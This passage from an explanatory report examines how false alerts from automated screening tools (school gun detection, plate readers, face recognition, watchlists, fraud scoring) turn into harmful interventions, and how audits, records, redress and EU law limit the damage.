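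Adding a second reviewer also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each reviewer independently recognises 67% of them, both will recognise only 45%. This may not matter much to a shop looking for a banned customer, but police looking for a kidnapper would lose more than half of their correct alerts. They could avoid most of that loss by giving the second officer different evidence. One officer could compare the photographs while the other asks the flagged person for identification, although this means stopping someone who may well be innocent.

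The Act's two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the rule is deemed disproportionate under European or national law. Governments can therefore drop the second reviewer in some settings where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

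## How an alert becomes an intervention

A reviewer's correct decision protects a harmless person only if it reaches the people who are about to act. It may be relayed by text message, phone call and police dispatcher, and the decision or the reviewer's doubts can get lost at any of these steps. All three played a part at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

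Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for guns. Trained staff in the district's safety department review each alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nothing more should happen. Other staff, including principals, get the same messages only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

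On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The table combines the district's timeline with details from later accounts.

| Time | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags Allen, and Omnilert's own staff approve the image | Omnilert and the students' lawsuit |
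| 7:04 | The alert goes out for review | The district |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police official who works with schools cancel it | The district |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | The district |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school | The lawsuit |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | The district |
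| Soon after | Officers, many with guns drawn, order the four boys to their knees and handcuff them | The lawsuit |

The software flagged a possible gun, and three people then decided that it was not one. The warning that reached the patrol cars left out both the word "possible" and the cancellation, so the first officer was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon".

### What the inspector general found and what the students allege

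Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and published its findings the next month. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Someone doing this on a phone can easily miss a later text saying that staff have cancelled the alert. The principal told investigators that they had noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that officers had cleared the grounds.

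The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it gave investigators no attendance logs to prove it. The inspector general also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

Investigators found no racial bias in the software. They said it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and that it analyzes objects without using race. This doesn't rule out bias, because software that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Comparing false alerts by group would test for this. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question that examining the software can't answer.

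The four students, all Black, sued the district, the police and Omnilert on 17 November 2026. They allege in their complaint that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). No court has ruled on their allegations.

The most important disagreement is over how the principal handled the message cancelling the alert. The inspector general said the principal missed it. Students allege in their lawsuit that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports a milder version, in which the principal did not acknowledge the notice and sent the school's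 officer a screenshot of Allen. A better phone app might have prevented the police response if the principal missed the message, but if the principal saw it and called the police anyway, the district needed a firmer rule about who may call them.

The students also say that the officers failed to review the picture they had before drawing their guns. Their lawyer told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that every officer had photographs of the boy holding the chips. Allen, who saw the flagged image afterwards, thought it looked like a bag of chips. A photograph protects well against a vague report, but only if an officer looks at it on the way.

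CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* says officers detained all four students and searched one, while other reports of the lawsuit say officers searched all four. The officers found no gun. According to the complaint, one officer thanked the boys for not running away, adding "that would have been a real problem".

### What the 99% figure counts

The district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general reported that fewer than 1% of them required alerting the police. Press coverage of the lawsuit changed the meaning of this figure by calling the other alerts false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* describes more than 99% of alerts as "false positives that did not require a police response". The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint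 After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says that 99% were false positives, without that qualifier.

The figure measures the share of alerts that did not need a call to the police. That is probably close to the share of false alerts, but the two can differ. Staff might not call the police about a toy gun or a security guard's pistol that the software correctly flagged, and some alerts that did go to the police may have been false. The figure covers only alerts, so it is not a false-positive rate and does not count guns the software missed. The Kenwood alert presumably belongs in the 99% because staff cancelled it, even though the police came.

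The students' lawyer says the county's schools get 12 false positives a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each camera would raise a false alert only about once every two years, but together they would raise about 4,400 a year. If one in 1,000 of those alerts still led to a police response after staff had cancelled it, armed police would confront harmless students about four times a year.

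The chance of a gun at Kenwood was also much lower than 1% because the alert had been cancelled. Suppose 1% of alerts concern a real gun, and reviewers cancel 98% of the false alerts and mistakenly cancel 10% of the real ones. Then about one in 970 cancelled alerts involves a gun.

### Fifteen recipients and one cancellation

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. If each of them independently had a 5% chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that all 15 would see it would be 0.95^15, or 46%, leaving a 54% chance that at least one person would still believe there was a gun.

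The three officials who cancelled the alert could hardly have missed the cancellation. If they were among the 15, the figure for the other 12 is 46%. Most people who miss a cancellation will not call the police, because they expect the safety staff to do it. If one in ten of those who missed it did call, about 7% of cancelled alerts sent to 15 people would lead to a mistaken call. At 12 alerts a day, the county would have almost one mistaken call a day, and somebody would surely have noticed. The risk per alert must be far smaller, but it still grows with every extra recipient.

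Alerting more people helps when the gun is real. If each person has a 5% chance of missing the original alert, a single recipient would miss one real gun in 20. Three recipients would all miss only one in 8,000, and the chance that at least one of them misses a cancellation is 14%. Three people provide nearly all the protection of 15, with much less risk of a stray call.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executives and police twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained administrators and its police partners. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, because reducing the chance that at least one of 15 recipients misses a cancellation from 54% to 5% would require each person to miss no more than about one in 290.

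A better remedy would be to make the link in the original message open a screen that shows whether staff have cancelled the alert. Police dispatchers could also call the safety office before sending anyone. Staff had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal contacted the school's officer, so one call would probably have ended the matter.

Omnilert first said that the system had "operated as designed". In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, a spokesperson says that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company's involvement ended once the event was marked as resolved. After the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised to the students and said the incident should not have happened. It told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" and that everyone who had received the alert also received the cancellation.

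Omnilert is right that the reviewers did their job, and the complaint says the district had configured the system to notify administrators and police. But sending an alarm to 15 phones and recalling it with another text is a weak point in the system, whoever chose the settings.

Omnilert also said that it sends anything that could be a firearm for human review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, Omnilert's software failed to detect the gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, and a survivor is suing the company.

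Omnilert's competitor ZeroEyes routes alerts differently, through an operations centre where former police officers and military veterans check each image around the clock (Fortune, 2024). School officials and local authorities hear about an alert only if these staff verify it, so when staff reject one, nobody at the school has to be told to stand down. But if staff verify a false alert by mistake, it reaches the school as a confirmed threat. Omnilert's staff, for example, had approved the Kenwood image before the district saw it.

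### How a possible match became a suicide bomber

In London in 2005, doubts that did not reach armed officers contributed to a man's death. On 21 July, four men tried to set off bombs on the city's transport network, two weeks after suicide bombers had killed 52 people there. An abandoned bag led police to a block of flats in Tulse Hill, south London. The next morning, surveillance officers watched the building for Hussain Osman, one of the men who had got away.

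Jean Charles de Menezes, a 27-year-old Brazilian electrician, lived in another flat in the same block. He left the building at about 9:33. The officer who should have filmed him was relieving himself and could only suggest that someone else take a look.

Officers followed de Menezes by bus for half an hour without firmly identifying him. According to the European Court of Human Rights' 2016 judgment in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom*, the control room asked the surveillance team how certain it was, as a percentage. The team said it could not give one but thought he was the suspect. The armed officers, who had arrived too late to stop him near the flats, believed they were chasing an identified suicide bomber. They ran into Stockwell underground station and shot him several times in the head on a train.

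In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under health and safety law of endangering the public. The inquest jury returned an open verdict in 2008. It found that commanders and armed officers had not received an accurate account of the surveillance officers' views on identification, and that this had contributed to Jean Charles de Menezes's death. Prosecutors did not charge any individual officer.

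Under the rule for acting, the officers might still have fired had they known how uncertain the identification was. The four bombs of 7 July killed an average of 13 people each. If shooting the wrong man kills one innocent person and letting a bomb explode kills 13, shooting leads to fewer expected innocent deaths whenever the chance of a bomb exceeds one in 14, or about 7%. A "possible" identification could exceed that threshold.

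But applying the rule requires estimating the chance that the man was carrying a bomb, as well as the chance that he was Osman. De Menezes wore a denim jacket and had no bag. Accurately reporting the identification as only "possible" would also have mattered most earlier that morning, when officers could have stopped him in the street and asked who he was. The original plan was to stop people after they left the flats and before they reached public transport. By the time he was on the train, the police had given up nearly every option except force.

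### When a plate number becomes a stolen car

Automatic number-plate readers produce similar mistakes in ordinary policing. In March 2009 a camera on a San Francisco police car read a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. It was late at night and the photograph was too blurred to check. The officers radioed the number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that a vehicle with that plate was stolen.

The dispatcher's confirmation was accurate but did not catch the error, because the dispatcher had looked up the misread number. That number belonged to a stolen grey truck, and Green was driving a dark red Lexus. A sergeant further along the road stopped behind Green at a red light but did not read the whole plate. Officers then pointed guns at Green, made Green kneel and applied handcuffs. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court sent the case back for a jury to decide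 whether the stop was lawful, and the city later settled for $495,000.

In August 2020 a plate reader in Aurora, Colorado, correctly read the number on Brittney Gilliam's car, which had Colorado plates. The same number belonged to a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Police acted on the match, ordering Gilliam and four girls aged 6 to 17 to lie face down in a car park and handcuffing some of them. Aurora agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million.

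In both cases, an officer could have found the error by comparing the vehicle with the record, which takes a few seconds and is safe to do from behind the vehicle. In San Francisco, the sergeant relied on officers who had not been able to read the plate, so the sergeant and the officers could each assume that the other had checked it. Neither case shows how often plate readers cause wrongful stops.

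### When a face match becomes a warrant

Angela Lipps lost six months because of a face-recognition match. Her arrest shows what can happen when officers act on a match nobody has checked. It was not pre-emptive, because police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating past bank thefts.

Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* describes a complaint alleging that armed agents took a woman from her town in Tennessee in July 2025. She says she had never been to North Dakota, did not look like the suspect on the bank's video, and lived about 1,200 miles away. No witness from the banks had picked her out. She lost her home, car and belongings while she was in jail, and is seeking $10 million.

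The match came from Clearview AI software licensed to the neighbouring West Fargo police. The complaint says that a Fargo detective sought the warrant without corroborating the match, although West Fargo and state policies forbid officers to rely on a match alone. If so, the warning that a match is only a lead was lost before the warrant was issued. The agents in Tennessee had a warrant naming her and no obvious reason to doubt that she was the right person.

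In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a wrongful-arrest suit in a similar case to proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a detective in Florence allegedly relied on face recognition alone to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraudster. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

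Meredith also found "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A magistrate who sees only a name cannot judge how reliable the identification is. A simple way to convey the uncertainty would be to require officers to state on the application that the suspect came from a face match, and what other evidence supports it.

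Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit and denied the detective immunity at this stage, but did not find the detective liable. The detective denies wrongdoing. Other courts do not have to follow a single trial judge's ruling. The ruling concerns arrests, which require stronger grounds than a brief stop, so it may not protect a driver whom police pull over to check a plate.

### Choosing a milder response

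Even a perfect relay would pass on some false alerts, and the harm they cause depends on how the people who receive them respond. Baltimore City's schools have far more false alerts than those in neighboring Baltimore County, but much less harm results. Students in 27 of the city's high schools walk through Evolv scanners, which process 14,000 entries each morning. About 30% trigger an alert, nearly all for items such as laptops and drink cans, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*.

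That is around 4,200 alerts a day, 350 times the number that the students' lawyer gives for the county's cameras. If staff at the door take two minutes to look in each bag, students together lose 140 hours a day. The system had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one, which is little benefit for so much lost time, though a school official thought it was deterring students from bringing weapons. But a bag search at the door does a student less harm than having to kneel in front of armed police.

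Responses can be ranked roughly by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to undo. The table gives invented figures for software that has flagged 1,000 harmless people and 10 attackers, with the same false-positive rate in every row.

| Response | Harm to each harmless person | Total harm to harmless people | Attackers who still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as watching a live camera | $1 | $1,000 | 8 |
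| Ask, such as requesting a look in a bag | $20 | $20,000 | 5 |
| Delay, such as holding a payment for an hour | $100 | $100,000 | 4 |
| Restrict, such as refusing entry for a day | $1,000 | $1 million | 2 |
| Detain | $20,000 | $20 million | 1 |
| Use force | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.5 |

Milder responses let more attackers through, so an agency has to compare each row with the next. Asking instead of observing adds $19,000 of harm and stops three more attackers, or about $6,000 for each. Detaining instead of restricting costs $19 million for one more attacker stopped. Using force instead of detaining costs nearly $2 billion for each extra attacker stopped, so it makes sense only if an attack would do at least that much damage.

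Agencies can also start with a mild response and escalate only if it fails to clear the person. Suppose staff question everyone, and the answers clear 950 of the 1,000 harmless people but also two of the ten attackers. Police then detain the rest, which stops nine tenths of the remaining attackers. Compared with detaining everyone immediately, this reduces the harm to harmless people from $20 million to about $1 million but raises the expected number of successful attackers from one to 2.8.

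Questioning first is therefore better only if an attack costs less than about $10.5 million, which is less than two lives at the value given earlier. If the threat is mass murder, immediate detention is better on these figures. If only one of the flagged people were an attacker, instead of ten, the limit would rise to about $105 million, so an agency with very low precision has much more reason to question people first.

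The best argument against escalating slowly is that people can die while police wait outside, which is why American police have trained since the Columbine school shooting in 1999 to go straight towards a gunman. That is the right drill when someone has heard shots, but at Kenwood there had been no shots, and no witness had reported a gun. In the 17 minutes after the cancellation, someone could have looked again through the same camera, or an officer could have stayed at a safe distance and looked at the photograph, before anyone pointed a gun at the boys.

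The harm from a reversible action also stays small only if someone reverses it. The table's figure of $1,000 for a restriction assumes that the restriction ends after a day. If each further day did as much harm, the total per person would reach $1 million, the table's figure for force, in less than three years.

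## How records, audits and redress limit the damage

A restriction on a harmless person lasts until somebody discovers the mistake and undoes it. The cost of an undetected error is therefore roughly

harm per month × months until correction × people affected

Suppose a system wrongly restricts 1,000 people a year. Each of them loses $500 a month in wages, missed trips or refused credit, and officials take 24 months on average to correct a mistake. Each year's mistakes then cost $12 million. A model that makes 10% fewer mistakes would save $1.2 million. Correcting mistakes in 12 months instead of 24 would save $6 million with the same model.

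Cutting correction time by 10% prevents as much damage as cutting mistakes by 10%, so the choice depends on which is easier. Halving a two-year delay may take only a deadline and some extra caseworkers, which is probably much easier than halving the error rate of a model that engineers have already tuned for years.

The formula leaves out immediate harm, such as an arrest. If each mistake also causes immediate harm of F, the total is 1,000 × (F + $12,000), and the more accurate model reduces the total more than faster correction does once F exceeds $48,000. Correction cannot help the passengers of an airliner that a crew has shot down by mistake.

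The delay in correcting a false positive includes the time needed to notice the error, investigate it and fix every copy of the record. Officials decided within about a day that Rahinah Ibrahim did not belong on the No Fly List, but related entries stayed in other databases for years.

### What an auditor needs

To find out why a system acted against someone, an auditor has to reconstruct the decision as it looked at the time.

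| What the agency stores | What an auditor can find with it | Who else might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data, as they stood at the time | A wrong birth date, an outdated entry or a stranger's record | The person flagged, unless it would expose a source |
| Version of the software or model | A fault that began with an update, and everyone else it affected | The supplier and outside experts |
| Score | A result that the stored data and software do not reproduce | The person flagged |
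| Threshold | A change that flagged more people | Legislators and often the public |
| Reviewer and the reasons given | Approvals without reasons, or a reviewer who never refuses | Supervisors and courts |
| Time of each step | Reviews that lasted seconds, or a cancellation that came too late | Supervisors and courts |
| Action | Officers who did more than the alert justified | The person flagged |
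| Later outcome | Precision, and differences between groups | The public, as totals |

An auditor who has the original data and software can rerun them to check that they produce the same score. The auditor can then change one entry, such as a mistyped birth date, to see whether it caused the alert. Chicago's police could not have done this, because they never had a copy of the model that scored people. A language model may answer differently each time, so an agency that uses one should also store the full instructions it received and its full output.

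Many databases overwrite old values, so a file that is correct today may have been wrong on the day of the arrest. Some events are never recorded. In an audit of how local police handle watchlist matches, GAO recommended that the FBI find out how consistently police report these encounters. Without those reports, nobody can count how often a match led police to escalate a traffic stop.

A full log of alerts fills up with information about harmless people. An officer who sees three old alerts may treat a driver as dangerous even if reviewers dismissed all three. Agencies can reduce this risk by hiding dismissed alerts from officers on patrol while giving auditors the full log.

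### How American travellers ask for a correction

An auditor may never open a particular file, so a wrongly flagged person usually has to start the correction. American travellers apply to DHS TRIP, TSA's redress programme. They describe online what happened at the airport or border and provide a copy of an identity document. If the complaint concerns the terrorist watchlist, the Threat Screening Center reviews it with the agency that nominated the person.

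The traveller eventually gets a letter, which may say that officials have made any necessary changes and may include a redress number to enter when booking. The letter usually doesn't say whether the traveller was on a list. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* found that the department generally does not tell travellers why they face extra screening.

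According to the latest public figures, in GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), US citizens, nationals and permanent residents submitted about 20,000 redress applications between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. Only 289, or 1.5%, came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. Many of the other applicants had complained about things like random searches.

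| Outcome of the 289 watchlist cases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on the list, mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less severe list | 9 | 3% |

Of the 268 applicants who were on the watchlist, officials removed or downgraded 97, or 36%. That is a lot for a list whose entries are supposed to rest on specific facts. Still, as with the 2007 figure for complaints, this rate doesn't apply to the whole list. Officials also sometimes remove people they initially had good reason to list, for example those who have since cut ties with a suspect.

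The speed of redress is harder to judge. The agencies had not set overall time limits for these cases, and GAO recommended that they do so. Applicants for redress who also sue may get a faster response because, under an informal policy, the Center gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any new information once it learns of the lawsuit.

### What Latif and Fikre could not find out

Until 2014, even people refused boarding could not get the government to confirm that they were on the No Fly List. Ayman Latif, a former US Marine, and 12 other travellers challenged this in *Latif v. Holder*, an earlier stage of the case that became *Kashem v. Barr*. They had applied for redress, but the replies neither confirmed nor denied that they were listed, so they could not rebut any reasons for listing them.

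In June 2014, Judge Anna Brown ruled that the government's redress process for the No Fly List violated the due process rights of 13 plaintiffs. She required the government to tell them whether they were on the list and to give those who were enough of the reasons for their listing that they could respond. The government also had to consider their evidence and keep it in the record for any court that reviewed the decision. She allowed it to withhold secret information case by case. That October, the government told seven of the 13, some of whom had been trying to find out for four years, that they were not on the list.

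The government then changed its procedure for all US citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding. They can now ask for confirmation that they are on the list and, where possible, the reasons, and TSA's administrator makes the final decision. Few people have used the later stages. In the period GAO studied, nine people asked for more information. Officials downgraded one of them, and the other eight cases were still open at the end of September 2023. One person took a case to the administrator and stayed on the list.

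In *Kashem v. Barr*, the appeals court accepted the new procedure as constitutionally sufficient, although the four remaining plaintiffs had not seen all the evidence against them.

Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, knew he was on the No Fly List but not why. According to his complaint, FBI agents told him at the US embassy in Sudan that he could not fly home, questioned him about his mosque in Portland, Oregon, and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He refused. In 2016, during his lawsuit, the government took him off the list without explanation. It then argued that the court had nothing left to decide, and an official declared that the government would not list him again based on the information it currently had.

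The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *FBI v. Fikre* in March 2024. The declaration did not rule out listing Fikre again if he did the same things as before, such as attending the same mosque, so the government had to show more before it could end the case. The justices did not order the government to reveal its reasons for listing him, and two of them wrote separately that it might not have to disclose classified information to end the case.

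The ruling makes it harder for an agency to end a lawsuit by quietly removing the plaintiff from the list. If agencies could always do that, each plaintiff might get relief, but no court would examine the practice that led to the listing.

### The case for secrecy

Officials keep the list secret because telling people they are on it could reveal how investigators work or whom they are watching. A real plotter could then change plans, destroy evidence or warn others. GAO reports that the FBI therefore instructs local police not to tell the people they stop that they are on the list.

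The argument against telling people whether they are listed is weaker for someone an airline has just turned away than for someone who has noticed nothing, because the first person has good reason to suspect a listing. A plotter could test this by buying a ticket. Official confirmation would still reveal a little more, because airlines also turn people away for other reasons, such as unruly behaviour on an earlier flight. The reasons for a listing deserve more protection than the listing itself, since a single detail may identify an informant.

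But withholding the reasons makes errors harder to find. In *A Game-Changing Ruling in the No-Fly List Case*, the law professor Jeffrey Kahn (2014) compares the problem with passport refusals during the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s, when a judge asked how an applicant could refute charges from sources closed to him. Kahn, who testified for Ibrahim, notes that the judge in her case also found the government's remedies inadequate.

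Governments can disclose part of the evidence in an unclassified summary. A specific summary, such as "You met a named man in Lahore on 3 May", lets the person rebut it with evidence, such as a hotel receipt from another city. Someone told only that "you associated with a terrorist organisation" can do no more than deny it. The summary Saad bin Khalid received was close to this vaguer example. There are too few official figures on people who asked for reasons to show whether summaries correct many errors.

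Another option is to let a lawyer with a security clearance read the secret file. Britain has used these lawyers, called special advocates, since 1997. They can argue that the evidence is thin or that an informant is unreliable, but after seeing the file they normally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent, so they may never learn that a suspicious meeting was, for example, a cousin's wedding. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detained people must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. Nobody seems to have measured how many mistaken decisions these advocates prevent.

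Independent inspectors can read many files instead of one, and there is better evidence, including the Justice Department inspector general's watchlist audits, that they find errors. Getting agencies to act is harder. In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, which agreed with them. By August the agencies had fully carried out one, although five months is a short time for such changes.

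The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counter-terrorism programmes, published a report on the watchlist on 23 January 2025. According to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, the board counted more than a million people on the main list, about 6,000 of them Americans. The board recommended changes to improve the list's integrity. Publishing even these totals helps, because outsiders can compare them with the number of complaints.

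Inspectors can also lose their posts. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) describes how the Trump administration dismissed all three of the board's Democratic members within about five weeks of the report. By April 2026 the board had one member left, according to *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (Nextgov, 2026). That month, its staff published a largely favourable report on a disputed surveillance power, and civil liberties groups questioned the report's validity. The staff report may have been right, but a favourable finding does little to reassure people who doubt an inspector's independence.

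### Counting the errors nobody reports

Complaints are a poor guide to how many people a system has harmed. If the board's figure of 6,000 Americans covers roughly the same group as the redress data, fewer than one in 20 of them applied for redress in almost 22 months. Many probably did not know they were listed. Others may have thought their searches were random or been afraid of attracting more attention.

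Suppose 2,000 entries on a list are wrong. If 30% of the people affected notice a problem, half of those have heard of the redress programme, and a fifth of those apply, officials receive 60 valid complaints. An agency that counts only these complaints will miss 97% of its errors.

An auditor who checks 1,000 entries at random would expect to find about 20 errors, and could then estimate with 95% confidence that between 1,300 and 3,100 entries on the whole list are wrong. This works because a random sample includes people who never complained.

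Showing that errors are very rare takes a much larger sample. If 2% of entries were wrong, an auditor would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 149. A clean sample of that size is therefore reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 2%. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 clean entries.

Agencies can sample different actions at different rates. They could check every new flight ban and one in 500 bag searches, since a wrong ban does far more harm. They should also sample people whom the system let through, because complaints rarely reveal missed threats. Sampling works well for finding mistaken identity and false records, but it can't show what a banned traveller would have done, because outcomes are observed only for people who were allowed to fly.

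### When may fraud software act alone?

A company can also use random audits to choose which decisions to automate. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) tests a method for this on financial data. The method uses two-threshold routing, in which software may approve transactions with low fraud scores and block those with high ones, while analysts decide the rest.

The software may act alone on a range of scores only if audits give enough evidence that its error rate there is within a limit. The company sets this limit before starting, for example fraud in no more than 2% of automatic approvals. Analysts then check a random share of all transactions. The method calculates the highest error rate reasonably consistent with their findings and adds an allowance for how much the risk may have changed since. If the total exceeds the limit, people keep making the decision.

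In one test period, for instance, audits had found 85 frauds among 6,643 low-scoring payments, or 1.3%. The upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.9%, just under the 2% limit, so the software could approve low-scoring payments. It approved 2,777 and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the automatic approvals. In total, analysts reviewed 798 of the 3,267 payments. The real share of fraud among the approved payments was 1.5%.

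| Data | Share audited at random | Decided by software | Reviewed by people, including audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| European card payments | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because people audit some of the software's decisions. These figures assume that the risk stays the same while the company waits for audit results.

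More auditing can reduce the total amount of human review. In a separate comparison using the online payments, people had to review 27.0% of transactions at an audit rate of 5%, but only 23.2% at a rate of 10%, because the extra evidence let the software decide more cases. At 30%, the audits themselves required so many reviews that the total rose to 37.6%.

Almost all of this automation was letting transactions through. The evidence supported automatic blocking only for the Bitcoin data, even though the limit allowed up to 5% of blocked transactions to be legitimate. A company following the method would have left most of the decisions that can harm an honest customer to people.

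The method's main weakness is its reliance on old evidence. Deng proves that a company cannot use past audits and current scores to guarantee today's error rate unless it assumes some limit on how fast the risk can change. Without that limit, the same records could fit a situation in which every current automatic decision is right and another in which every one is wrong. Allowing for faster change quickly reduces how much the company can automate. When the allowance was 2.5% of the error limit per period, automation fell to 5.4% for both kinds of payment and 59.5% for Bitcoin. At 10%, it fell to zero for all three.

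The review workload can also rise well above its average. People reviewed 46% of card transactions on average, but had to review all of them in at least one period in 20. A company that hired only enough analysts for the average would have too few in those periods and no good way to handle the extra work.

Deng simulated the audits and delays, and no real analysts took part. The method gives every error the same weight, whether a missed fraud was worth $50,000 or $5. It also assumes that an audit eventually reveals whether a transaction was fraudulent. A bank can often find that out by asking the customer, but no such check exists for a flight ban.

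### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this record-keeping compulsory. It classifies many police and border systems as high-risk, including software that assesses whether a traveller poses a security risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to log events automatically, and under Article 26 the authorities that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

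The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, for which logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. These records cover several items in the table above, but not what later happened to the person. Keeping logs for six months may also not be long enough, since people like the *Latif* plaintiffs can wait years to learn of a decision.

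Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an authority relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them. The authority must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But other EU or national laws can restrict this right, and police may withhold information that would obstruct an investigation. The Act's national security exemption also applies to these duties. Police and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database.

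These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so lawyers may argue about whether it is also delayed, but it will be hard to use before the rules for high-risk systems apply.

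Some systems may have longer to comply. Under the original text of the EU AI Act, AI components of the EU's large border and police databases had until the end of 2030 if they were in use before August 2027.

A 2016 EU directive requires police to keep logs showing when and why someone consulted or disclosed a person's data and, as far as possible, who did it. An auditor could use these logs to find an officer who looked up a neighbour, but the logs don't have to include the score, the threshold or the version of the model that flagged someone.

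## Whether past wrongful pre-emption predicts the errors of automated systems

Many of the mistakes described so far began with people. An FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes for Rahinah Ibrahim, and Canadian police called Maher Arar an extremist without good grounds. One could argue from such cases that automated systems will also make mistakes when they act pre-emptively, because people doing the same job often have.

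Predicting the errors of automated systems from past wrongful pre-emption is an argument by analogy, and it works only if the conditions that produce errors are similar in both. Real threats must be about as rare, the software must use similar evidence, the officials who set its threshold must face similar incentives, and victims and auditors must have similar means of correcting mistakes. The cause of the old error must also be one that software can share. A false database entry can mislead a program as well as a clerk, but a clerk's mistake caused by fatigue is little help in predicting a program's errors.

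Official inquiries have examined three well-known state decisions closely enough to test whether past wrongful pre-emption predicts the errors of automated systems. In each case, bad data and bad inference are separate from the political choice of how to respond to a suspected threat.

### The removal of Japanese Americans

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066. The army used it to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and hold them in guarded camps inland.

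Congress set up a commission in 1980 to review the order and recommend remedies. The commission held 20 days of hearings, according to the summary of its report reproduced in Digital History's *Personal Justice Denied*. It found no military necessity for the order and blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership" (quoted in Kutay, 2021).

Some of the data were bad, including reports of secret signals to Japanese ships that government radio experts could not confirm. The inference was worse, because General John DeWitt, the army commander on the West Coast, argued that the absence of sabotage so far was a sign that sabotage was coming. Harmless people commit no sabotage either, so if both sabotage and its absence count as evidence of a threat, nothing can clear them.

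The treatment of other groups shows how much of the removal was a political choice. Japan had attacked Hawaii, where more than a third of the population had Japanese ancestry, yet the authorities removed only 1,875 Japanese American residents from the islands, according to a summary held by the National Archives. The government also interned some Germans and Italians, but it did not remove them from the coast as a group.

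A threat score could repeat this decision if analysts included ancestry or a close substitute, such as surname or neighbourhood. Someone would have had to write the rule linking ancestry to threat, because a model needs examples of what it predicts, and the commission found no documented sabotage or spying by Japanese Americans on the West Coast.

The score could also conceal the prejudice, because a score of 74 calculated from surnames, travel and money sent abroad looks neutral, unlike an order aimed at one ancestry. But an auditor with access to the software could run it on German and Italian residents with similar records and measure the difference in scores, which nobody could do with DeWitt's judgment.

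### A soil sample from Khartoum

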